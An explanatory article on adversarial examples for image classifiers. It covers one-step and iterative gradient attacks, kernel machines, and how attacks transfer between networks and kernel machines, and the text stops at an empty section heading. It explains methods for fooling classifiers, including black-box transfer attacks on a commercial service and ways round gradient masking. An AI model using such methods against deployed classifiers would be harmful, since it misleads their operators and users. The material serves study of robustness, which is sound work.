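# Transfer of adversarial examples between neural networks and kernel machines, and why one-step gradient attacks carry over

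## What are one-step attacks, kernel machines and transfer?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In a well-known case, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added to its pixels still looks like a panda to a person, but a neural network labels it a gibbon. An adversarial example made for one model often fools others too, including models the attacker never examined. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare an input on their own model and use it against someone else's. It is also puzzling, since the two models may work on quite different principles.

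A neural network passes its input through layers of adjustable weights, while a kernel machine compares the input with its training examples and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. What an experiment attacked and what it counted partly determine how well adversarial examples transfer between the two, and why an attack as crude as one step along the gradient can still work on the other model.

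The subject grew out of work on security software. Early attacks covered linear classifiers and a few others with simple decision regions, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). Then, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines (SVMs, defined below) and small neural networks. The attack worked almost as well when computed on a stand-in model trained on only 100 files, though the stand-in was always the same type as the model under attack. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network put an image in a chosen wrong class,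 and found that some of the changed images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced that slow search with a single gradient computation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the tests of transfer to every pairing of five kinds of model in *Transferability in Machine Learning*.

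### The budget and the attacker's knowledge

Let x be the original input and δ a change to it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines δ as an adversarial perturbation within a budget ε if its size is at most ε and the model assigns x + δ to a different class from x. One-step attacks usually measure size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. On images whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 lets every pixel shift simultaneously by up to a quarter of the range.

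Goodfellow and colleagues justified this norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. Their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, used much larger changes, up to 0.25 of the range. They argued that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

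Other papers limit the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels (the ℓ1 norm), and the same ε allows a different amount of change under each norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 allows a Euclidean length of up to 7 and a total change of up to 196. In their demonstration on digits, Biggio and colleagues limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 255. That is about 19.6 on the same scale, a tenth of the total the ℓ∞ limit allows.

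In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate model and then gives the resulting example to the target model, so the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients.

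The knowledge an attacker needs to build the surrogate varies a good deal. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, collects fresh data from the same source, and where possible labels those data with the target's own answers. Papernot and colleagues, in attacks on commercial services, started from 100 images and queried the target for labels. In their comparison of model types, however, they trained every model themselves on the same 50,000 images, so the comparison measures how much the models have in common under favourable conditions, not what an outsider could achieve. Attackers can also use surrogates against models that have no gradient. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, mentions decision trees and random forests as examples.

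### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here f is the surrogate model, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The input gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image, whereas training differentiates with respect to the weights. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero), and ε sets how much each pixel changes.

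If three pixels have values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, with gradient entries 0.03, −1.7 and 0.0004, an attack with a budget of 0.1 changes them to 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. The third pixel moves as far as the second, although its gradient entry is more than four thousand times smaller in magnitude. Moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign increases the loss most under an ℓ∞ limit if the loss is close to linear over the step, which the method assumes. If a pixel would leave the valid range, the attacker clips it to 0 or 1.

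Iterative attacks repeat the step and recompute the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))),

where t counts the steps, α is the size of one step and Π is the projection. The projection moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. Under the ℓ∞ norm this is very simple: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to exactly ε.

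Suppose α is 0.04 and the budget is again 0.1. If a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign for three steps, the pixel moves 0.12 and the projection returns it to 0.1. If the gradient changes sign after the second step, the pixel moves up 0.08 and then down 0.04, ending 0.04 from its original value. The final perturbation therefore depends on how the surrogate's gradient changes along the way, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image.

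Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within the budget. Without the random start, the method is called iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) or the basic iterative method. With one step of size ε from the original image, PGD is the same as FGSM. Each step requires one gradient computation, and *Stop Walking in Circles!* notes that an accurate estimate of a model's robustness may need to allow for thousands of steps. The extra steps raise the surrogate's loss, but the target is a different model, so they don't necessarily make the attack transfer better.

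### Kernel machines

A kernel machine gives an input x the score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The kernel K is a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs, and training determines the weights αᵢ. With two classes, the sign of the score decides the class, and SVMs usually add a constant to the score before taking its sign. With more classes, each αᵢ holds one number per class, and the highest score decides the class. Suppose we want the function that best fits the training data, subject to a penalty on its complexity as measured by the kernel. The representer theorem, which Yadav and colleagues cite to justify this form, guarantees that the solution is a sum of this kind.

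The score is linear in the weights, which makes training comparatively easy, but it is generally not linear in x. How it varies with x depends on the kernel. Four kernels recur in the experiments:

| Kernel | K(x, z) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ⟨x, z⟩ | The whole machine reduces to one weight vector |
| Polynomial | (⟨x, z⟩ + c)ᵖ | Responds to products of up to p features |
| Gaussian (or RBF) | exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²) | Falls slowly at first, then very fast |
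| Laplacian | exp(−‖x − z‖ / σ) | Falls fast at first, with a longer tail |

The notation ⟨x, z⟩ means the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and σ is the bandwidth, the distance within which two points still count as similar. At a distance of σ, the Gaussian kernel is 0.61 and the Laplacian is 0.37. Both are 0.14 at 2σ, and at 3σ the Gaussian is 0.01 and the Laplacian is 0.05. Some papers write the Gaussian kernel with γ in place of 1/(2σ²), so a large γ means a narrow kernel. "Laplacian" is also ambiguous, because Yadav and colleagues use Euclidean distance in it and Biggio and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences.

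Kernel ridge regression, kernel logistic regression and the kernel SVM all produce a score of this form, but training minimises a different loss in each. For a label y of +1 or −1, ridge regression uses the square loss (y − f(x))², logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), and the SVM uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)). If an example has label +1 and a score of 3, well on the correct side, the square loss is 4 because the score overshoots its target of 1, while the logistic loss is about 0.05 and the hinge loss is 0. If the score is −1, on the wrong side, the three losses are 4, about 1.3 and 2.

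If an attacker puts the SVM's own hinge loss into the FGSM formula, the gradient at that well-classified example is zero and the attack does nothing. The square loss rises as the score moves further above 1, so an attack using it pushes the example away from the decision boundary. An attacker can use a different loss instead. Yadav and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, to attack all their models, regardless of how they had trained them. Biggio and colleagues lowered the score directly, without using a loss.

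### Which SVM, and which RBF?

With the linear kernel, the sum simplifies to f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, where w = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. A linear SVM is thus a linear classifier with a particular training loss, and its score has the same gradient, w, at every input. The gradient of a Gaussian or Laplacian SVM varies with the input, so evidence that attacks transfer between a network and a linear SVM is only weak evidence that they transfer between a network and one of these nonlinear SVMs.

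The distinction matters most for the results of Papernot and colleagues, which are often used as evidence about "SVMs" in general. Their overview of model types lists the SVM as neither linear nor differentiable, but their experimental set-up describes a linear SVM, with one classifier for each digit against all the others. They attacked it by moving each image a fixed Euclidean distance against the weight vector of its correct class. Unlike FGSM, this keeps the relative sizes of the weights. Their nearest-neighbour model is in some ways closer to a nonlinear kernel machine. To obtain a gradient, they replaced the label of the single nearest image with an average over all training labels, weighted by exp(−‖x − z‖²), where x is the input and z is a training image. Like a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, this model uses the input's similarity to training images, but it has no trained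 weights.

"RBF" stands for radial basis function, a function that depends only on the distance from some centre. Biggio and colleagues attacked an SVM with an RBF kernel, which is a Gaussian kernel machine. The "shallow RBF network" of Goodfellow and colleagues is a much smaller model. It computes the probability of a class as exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)), where μ is a centre and the matrix β sets how quickly the value falls off around it. A Gaussian kernel machine trained on 50,000 digits can have 50,000 such bumps, positive and negative, which together can form an intricate boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues give the RBF network as an example of a low-capacity model, so its behaviour under attack is weak evidence about kernel machines.

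### Counting transfer

The most common measure of transfer is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. For each pair of models, Papernot and colleagues report the percentage of examples built to fool model A that model B also gets wrong, though their formal definition is slightly different and counts the inputs on which B's answer changes. The weakness of the measure is that B may have misclassified some of these images before they were altered.

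A second measure, the target's drop in accuracy, takes this into account, and the difference can be large. Szegedy and colleagues included a linear classifier that they had deliberately constrained so heavily in training that it fitted the digits badly. It misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples made for a network with two hidden layers and 21.2% of the same images unaltered, so its accuracy did not drop, though the result would look like moderate transfer from the error rate alone. Testing only on images that the models classify correctly before alteration avoids the problem and makes the two measures agree. Yadav and colleagues did this in one comparison of robustness, using 388 images of clothing that all their models had classified correctly.

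Some papers instead report how often both models choose the same wrong class. This is a stricter test of whether the models share a weakness, since two models can fail on the same image for unrelated reasons. The result depends heavily on the denominator. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network and passed the examples that fooled it to their RBF network, which gave the same wrong answer for 16.0% of them. Among the examples that both models got wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the RBF network misclassified about 29% of the examples it was given.

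Even a real drop in accuracy may not come from the attack's direction. Any large enough change to an image degrades a classifier, and a fragile target will fail on altered images however they were made. Comparing the attack with random noise of equal size tests for this. Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison for two networks with hidden layers of different sizes. The second network misclassified 2.1% of clean test images, 2.6% of images with random noise, and 26.2% of images altered by about the same amount to fool the first network. Nearly all of the increase in errors was therefore due to the direction of the change.

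Noise does so little because its effects mostly cancel. If each of 784 pixels can change a score by one unit, moving them all in the harmful direction changes it by 784 units, while moving each up or down at random typically changes it by only 28, the square root of 784. The fairest control for a one-step sign attack is to add +ε or −ε to each pixel with equal probability, because the result matches the attack in every norm, apart from any clipping at the edge of the pixel range. Noise drawn uniformly from the interval between −ε and ε stays within the same per-pixel limit but has only about 58% of the Euclidean length, so using it as the control makes the attack look better than it is.

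## Why can a single gradient step fool a model at all?

A single gradient step can fool a model when the model's score changes almost in proportion to the size of the step and many input features can change at once. The clearest case is a linear classifier, where the one-step attack is the best an attacker can do.

### Linear scores

Suppose a model gives an input x the score ⟨w, x⟩, and the attacker wants to lower it. A change δ adds ⟨w, δ⟩ to the score, which is the sum of wⱼδⱼ over all d inputs. Under an ℓ∞ budget each δⱼ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so a single term can lower the score by at most ε|wⱼ|. Setting δⱼ = −ε · sign(wⱼ) achieves this in every term simultaneously, and the score falls by

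ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The gradient of a linear score w·x is w, so the FGSM step subtracts ε sign(w) from the input. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any change of at most ε per coordinate can achieve. Adding or subtracting ε at random in each coordinate typically moves the score by only ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w.

For an image of 784 pixels, a budget of 0.1 per pixel, and weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, the average size of a weight is about 0.8s. The attack then moves the score by about 62.6s, while random signs move it by about 2.8s, roughly 22 times less. If the pixels have a typical size of 1 and the weights are independent of them, the score before the attack is typically about 28s. Changing every pixel by a tenth of its typical size is more than enough to reverse the sign of most scores, while noise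 of the same size barely affects them.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM with a budget of ε = 0.25. In a two-class linear model, if we ignore clipping, the attack reduces every example's margin (its score, counted as positive on the correct side) by the same ε‖w‖₁, so only examples that started with a larger margin are still classified correctly.

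With ten classes, FGSM is no longer exact. The best change for making class k overtake the correct class y follows the signs of wₖ − w_y. FGSM follows the signs of an average of these differences over all the wrong classes, weighted by the model's probabilities. This is a good approximation if the model gives one wrong class a much higher probability than the others.

Each input adds to the total change in the score, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that this change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, provided the average weight stays the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the average weight shrinks as d grows. Practitioners start training with weights of typical size 1/√d so that a neuron's output has the same scale however many inputs it has. The change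 in the score then grows like √d. In the example above, changing each input by about 0.045 moves the score by its own typical size. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the same calculation gives about 0.003.

### Are neural networks linear enough?

When Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM in 2014, they argued that neural networks are too linear to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model. A common explanation for adversarial examples at the time was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose these units because they make networks easier to train. Networks with S-shaped activations need careful tuning to stay in the range where the curve is nearly straight.

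"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports white-box FGSM attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.25. A softmax classifier, which is linear apart from the final conversion of scores to probabilities, had an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made against it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with a budget of 0.1, measured on rescaled pixel values.

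The direction of the step mattered. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise of ±0.25 in every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

These error rates show that one step can cross a network's decision boundary, but they are weaker evidence that the score changes linearly along that step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested linearity on an image of a 4 by varying ε and plotting the network's ten class scores. The scores formed nearly straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. However, the test covered only one image and one direction, and a budget of 0.25 is large.

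Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the idea more systematically, with much smaller changes. For a small step, the loss should rise by approximately ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, the linear result with the input gradient in place of w. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularisation and adversarial training, then attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. Regardless of the training method, the average size of a network's input gradient almost perfectly predicted the share of images on which the attack could fool it. PGD could have exploited curvature in the loss that the initial gradient does not capture, but for changes this small, the initial gradient evidently accounted for most of the vulnerability.

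They also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, which adds inputs but no information. After training, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries grew in proportion to √d, as their theory predicts for untrained networks. Networks trained on larger images were easier to fool but no less accurate. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, so the √d growth isn't inevitable.

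Real high-resolution images show the same tendency less cleanly. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank three sets of photographs and generated images to four sizes and trained separate networks on each. They used an iterative attack and measured distortion by the mean squared change per pixel. The distortion needed to fool one network on 90% of JPEG-compressed pictures of seeds fell from 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ at 64 × 64 pixels to 6.63 × 10⁻⁶ at 400 × 400, a 4.4-fold fall for a 39-fold increase in pixels. If the margins and the Euclidean length of the gradient had stayed the same, the linear account would predict a 39-fold fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from the geometry of the data and how much from the networks.

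### The input gradient of a kernel machine

A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel has no linear layers, and its score levels off far from the training data. Its gradient is nonetheless simple. Biggio and colleagues derived the gradients of several kernels for their attacks on SVMs, and for the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ the result is

∇f(x) = (1/σ²) Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x).

Each vector xᵢ − x points from the input to a training point. Moving along the gradient raises the score and takes the input towards training points with positive weights and away from those with negative weights. An attacker who wants to lower the score moves the opposite way. Each training point's pull is zero at the point itself, greatest at a distance of σ, and about a twentieth of its maximum at 3σ. For the polynomial kernel, each training point instead contributes αᵢ p(⟨x, xᵢ⟩ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ, which doesn't fade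 with distance.

Consider a machine with two training points, (1, 0) with weight +1 and (−1, 0) with weight −1, and a bandwidth of 1. The input is x = (0.5, 0.3). Its similarity to the positive point is exp(−0.17) = 0.844 and to the negative point exp(−1.17) = 0.310, so the score is 0.533 and the machine assigns it to the positive class. The gradient is

0.844 · (0.5, −0.3) − 0.310 · (−1.5, −0.3) = (0.887, −0.160).

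A one-step sign attack lowers the score by decreasing the first coordinate and increasing the second. With a budget of 0.6, it reaches (−0.1, 0.9), where the score is −0.081 and the class has flipped. The score falls by 0.614, which is within about 2% of the linear estimate, ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ = 0.6 × (0.887 + 0.160) = 0.628.

The forecast is less accurate at other budgets:

| Budget ε | Score after the step | Actual fall | Linear forecast |
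|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| 0.6 | −0.081 | 0.614 | 0.628 |
| 1.0 | −0.240 | 0.773 | 1.047 |
| 2.0 | −0.060 | 0.593 | 2.095 |

At a step size of 0.3, the score falls faster than the forecast, and by 0.6 the errors have nearly cancelled. At 2.0, the input is far from both training points and the score has moved back towards zero. The class stays flipped at all three step sizes, so an attack can succeed with steps much too large for the forecast to be accurate.

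Even at 0.6, FGSM doesn't find the worst change within the budget. Moving to (−0.1, 0) would give a score of −0.121. In this machine the second coordinate only scales the score towards zero, so increasing it helps the attack while the score is positive and hinders it once the score is negative. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it would move the second coordinate back after the score turned negative.

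We can see why the step works from an exact formula. After a change δ, the score of any Gaussian kernel machine without a constant term is

f(x + δ) = exp(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²) · Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) exp(⟨δ, xᵢ − x⟩ / σ²).

The factor in front is the same for every training point, so it cannot change the sign of the score. The exponentials inside the sum reweight the training points according to whether δ moves the input towards or away from each. In the example, they multiply the positive point's contribution by 0.62 and the negative point's by 2.05, which is enough to flip the sign. The inner product ⟨δ, xᵢ − x⟩ is a sum over all the input coordinates, so small changes to many pixels accumulate as they do in a linear model. The linear approximation holds if these inner products and the squared length of δ are small compared with σ², so it is more accurate for wide kernels and short steps.

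### One step on random networks

In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step suffices for almost all networks of a certain kind. The network has k neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ(⟨wₗ, x⟩).

The entries of each weight vector wₗ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, each aₗ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function. The input has Euclidean length √d, and the sign of f decides the class. The theorem covers ReLUs and smooth activations whose slope is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. The number of neurons must exceed a power of a logarithm and be smaller than exponential in d; for ReLUs the upper limit is roughly exp(d^0.24).

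Under these conditions, and for large enough d, a single step along or against the gradient reverses the sign of f with probability as close to 1 as desired. A higher probability requires a somewhat longer step, but the step's length doesn't depend on d, so its size relative to the input shrinks like 1/√d.

The proof combines bounds on the score, the gradient and the curvature:

- The score f(x) is unlikely to exceed a constant, because it is a sum of many independent terms with random signs, scaled down by √k.
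- The length of the gradient is unlikely to fall below another constant.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d. For smooth activations, the curvature in every direction is at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

If the model's output starts at a bounded value and its gradient stays large, an attacker who follows the gradient to lower the output reaches zero within a bounded distance. The third bound, which limits how much the gradient changes, needs a different argument for ReLUs because they have a kink. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a short step switches only a small fraction of the neurons on or off, so most of the gradient stays the same.

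For wide ReLU networks, the size of the score and the length of the gradient are both typically about 0.71, so a step of length 1 is typically enough to reverse the score's sign. With 784 inputs, x has length 28, and the step is 3.6% of that. In experiments on random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues reversed the sign for every input they tried once the dimension and the width were above 50. They found the same with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper networks needed a larger input dimension and more neurons.

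The theorem isn't strictly about FGSM, because this step is a plain gradient step measured in the ℓ2 norm, but the difference is small for this kind of network. The entries of the gradient are close to independent Gaussians, so a sign step of the same Euclidean length makes about 80% as much progress. The gradient also stays nearly constant whichever direction the input moves, so a step about 25% longer makes up the shortfall. In the example with 784 inputs, that means changing each coordinate by about 0.045, the same as for a random linear score.

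Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) drops the upper limit on width and covers deeper fully connected networks. It shows only that the score is approximately linear along the gradient, which is all the attack needs. The result also holds for Gaussian processes, the random functions that such networks approach as their width goes to infinity. This is closer to kernel machines, because a kernel determines how a Gaussian process's values at different inputs are correlated, but the function is still random and not fitted to data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single step of bounded length also works on random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers. The proof requires a smooth activation, which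 rules out ReLUs.

These theorems are all about networks with random weights. They show that an ordinary architecture is vulnerable before it has learned anything, so neither overfitting nor a peculiarity of the data is needed to explain the weakness. Training can destroy a network's near-linearity, however, so the theorems don't establish that trained networks are as close to linear.

### When the linear forecast fails

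In the preprint of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues give a simple bound on how much the actual change in any smooth score can differ from the change estimated from the gradient. Suppose a plain gradient step should change the score by η. If the gradient changes by no more than a tenth of its length anywhere within one step's distance of the original input, the actual change is within a tenth of η. Strong curvature makes the bound useless, because the gradient at the original input then describes only a small part of the path.

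In a Gaussian kernel machine, the bandwidth σ sets the scale of the curvature. At the earlier input (0.5, 0.3), reducing σ from 1 to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.014. The linear forecast for a step of 0.6 is then a fall of 0.171, twelve times what is needed to reach zero. The actual score after the step is about −1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The class flips, but adding even a tiny positive constant to the score would have prevented it.

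A narrow kernel can also send the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the input is at (1.3, 0.3), slightly beyond the positive training point. With σ = 2, the first entry of the gradient is 0.220, so the attack moves the input left towards the negative point and flips the class once the budget exceeds 1.3. With σ = 1, the distant negative point has too little influence, so the entry becomes −0.118 and the attack moves the input right, away from both training points. A step of 0.6 cuts the score from 0.846 to 0.435, but no step in that direction will flip the class.

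Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found both problems in SVMs with Gaussian kernels. They attacked ten-class MNIST models with up to 30 plain gradient steps. The attack succeeded on about 92% of images when the kernel width σ was 3.2 and on about 24% when it was 1, although the narrower kernel gave higher accuracy on unaltered digits (95% against 87%). In two-class models, the success rate for getting 1s classified as 2s fell sharply, from 90.1% to 36.3%, as σ went from 2.24 to 2.0.

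The narrow SVMs were still easy to fool. Han and Rubinstein's first attack lowered the score of the current class, but it often lowered the runner-up's score too, so the current class stayed on top. When they instead followed the gradient of the ratio between the two scores, the attack on the models with σ = 1 succeeded every time, with about the same total change to the pixels as in the earlier successful cases. This is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients are a poor guide to the adversarial examples that exist nearby. Biggio and colleagues had also warned that descent can stall in flat regions far from the training data. They added a term to the objective that draws the attack towards known examples of the target class.

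A loss can flatten out even when the score does not. With the logistic loss and a margin of m, the gradient of the loss is, up to sign, the gradient of the score multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(m)). That factor is about 0.05 for a margin of 3 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a margin of 20. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so in exact arithmetic the small factor doesn't affect it. But a program that calculates the factor as 1 minus the predicted probability in 32-bit arithmetic will round it to zero at a margin of 20, which makes every sign zero and leaves the image unchanged. The hinge loss has the same effect at that margin even without rounding. Differentiating the score directly avoids the problem in both cases.

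Training on one-step attacks can produce a network that resists those attacks but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a network trained on one-step FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Over 100 batches, its accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% and it continued to resist FGSM. The cosine between the directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so the initial gradient no longer indicated the direction of the stronger attack. Pan suggests that large margins create a flat region in which short attacks stall. Consistent with this, accuracy against a PGD attack with only three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as accuracy against the ten-step attack fell.

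## How well do attacks made on one kind of model fool the other?

FGSM uses only the surrogate's gradient, so its step may affect a different kind of target quite differently. In experiments on handwritten digits, examples made on neural networks often fooled linear classifiers but fooled an RBF network much less often. Examples made on other kinds of model usually failed to fool a neural network. Few researchers have tested transfer between a neural network and a nonlinear kernel machine. In one such experiment, the kernel machine's accuracy fell steeply, but much of the fall may have been unrelated to the attack's direction.

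### Choosing the same wrong digit

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the examples that fooled their deep maxout network, apparently made with FGSM, to a softmax classifier and the RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network on 54.6% of the examples, and the RBF network did so on 16.0%. Among the examples that each classifier got wrong, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's answer on 84.6%, and the RBF network matched it on 54.3%.

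These figures imply that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the examples and the RBF network about 29%. The attack therefore fooled the softmax classifier a little over twice as often as the RBF network, but the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network more than three times as often as the RBF network did.

The RBF network's 54.3% agreement with the maxout network is far above the 11% expected from picking one of the nine wrong digits at random, but that baseline is too low because some digits resemble each other. A badly drawn 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so two unrelated models will often make the same mistake about it. An agreement rate for digits altered at random would have been a better comparison, but Goodfellow and colleagues don't give one. They report that the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, almost as often as with the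 maxout network, and conclude that the RBF network's behaviour has a strong linear component.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked the RBF network directly, using FGSM with a budget of 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A ten-class softmax classifier's confidence in its top class can't fall below 10%, because its probabilities add up to 1. The RBF network computes a separate probability for each class, and all of them shrink when the input is far from every centre. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples because of this low confidence. The immunity only helps a system that rejects low-confidence answers, since one that always accepts the top class would have been wrong more than half the time.

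The RBF network's 29% error rate on the maxout network's adversarial examples is about half its 55.4% error rate under direct attack, so roughly half of the attack's effect may have carried over. This estimate is loose because Goodfellow and colleagues don't give the perturbation size for the transfer test or the RBF network's error rate on unaltered digits, and they tested the RBF network only on examples that had already fooled the maxout network.

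### Linear classifiers, networks and nearest neighbours

Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples on five kinds of model trained on MNIST and measured the error rates of all five models on them. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a convolutional network, logistic regression and a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier. For the linear SVM, they moved each image a distance of 5 against a weight vector. They chose these settings to make the attacks similar in size, with pixels changing by about 11.5% of their range on average. An FGSM step of 0.25 changes pixels by less than 25% on average because most MNIST pixels are black, and clipping cancels any step that would make them darker. They couldn't match the size of the attack on the decision tree, which changed pixels by only about 1% on average.

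The SVM was fooled most often by examples made on logistic regression, misclassifying 91.43% of them. The decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the same examples. Logistic regression and this SVM are both linear classifiers fitted to the same images, so it isn't surprising that the weights of one are a good guide to attacking the other.

The network's examples were less effective against the SVM. Papernot and colleagues note that examples made on logistic regression transferred better than the network's to every target except the network itself. In the opposite direction, the network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model they came from, so examples made on the SVM fooled it at most 38.27% of the time. The true figure may be much lower, because the range may include FGSM examples made on the network itself. The 0.82% figure probably shows no transfer,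 since a good network makes about that many errors on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, for instance, misclassified 0.94% of them.

The nearest-neighbour classifier also resisted examples made on other kinds of model. This result may be more relevant here than the SVM's because the classifier resembles a Gaussian kernel machine, though trained weights can give a kernel machine a very different decision boundary.

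To measure transfer between models of the same kind, Papernot and colleagues split the training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images and trained one model of each kind on each set. With a budget of 0.3, examples made on one logistic regression fooled another more than 94% of the time. Between networks the rate was at least 49%, so a one-step attack on a network can fail about half the time even when the surrogate has the same architecture as the target. Transfer between SVMs was weaker than between logistic regressions, but the SVMs were also attacked with a different method.

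Papernot and colleagues' attack on Amazon's machine learning service is a clearer test of transfer from a network to a linear model. They uploaded MNIST to the service, which trained a classifier with 92.17% accuracy on test images, and then trained surrogates on the labels it returned. FGSM examples made on a convolutional network fooled the service 87.44% of the time after 800 queries and 96.78% after 6,400. With a logistic regression surrogate, the rates were 96.19% and 96.43%. They later found in Amazon's documentation that the service used logistic regression. With enough queries, a network was as good a surrogate for this linear target as a model of the target's own kind. However, the perturbation budget was 0.3, and the service would have misclassified about 8% of the images without any attack.

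Attackers may find it harder to use an SVM as the surrogate for a network. When Papernot and colleagues trained linear SVMs on a network's labels, the SVMs reproduced only 11.98% of them, little better than guessing among ten digits. Logistic regression, which is also linear, reproduced about 65% to 69%. The SVMs probably did badly because of how the researchers chose the images to query, a method they had adapted for SVMs, and they suggested trying others. The result doesn't show that attacks computed on a well-trained SVM would fail against a network.

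### A Gaussian-kernel SVM on edge features

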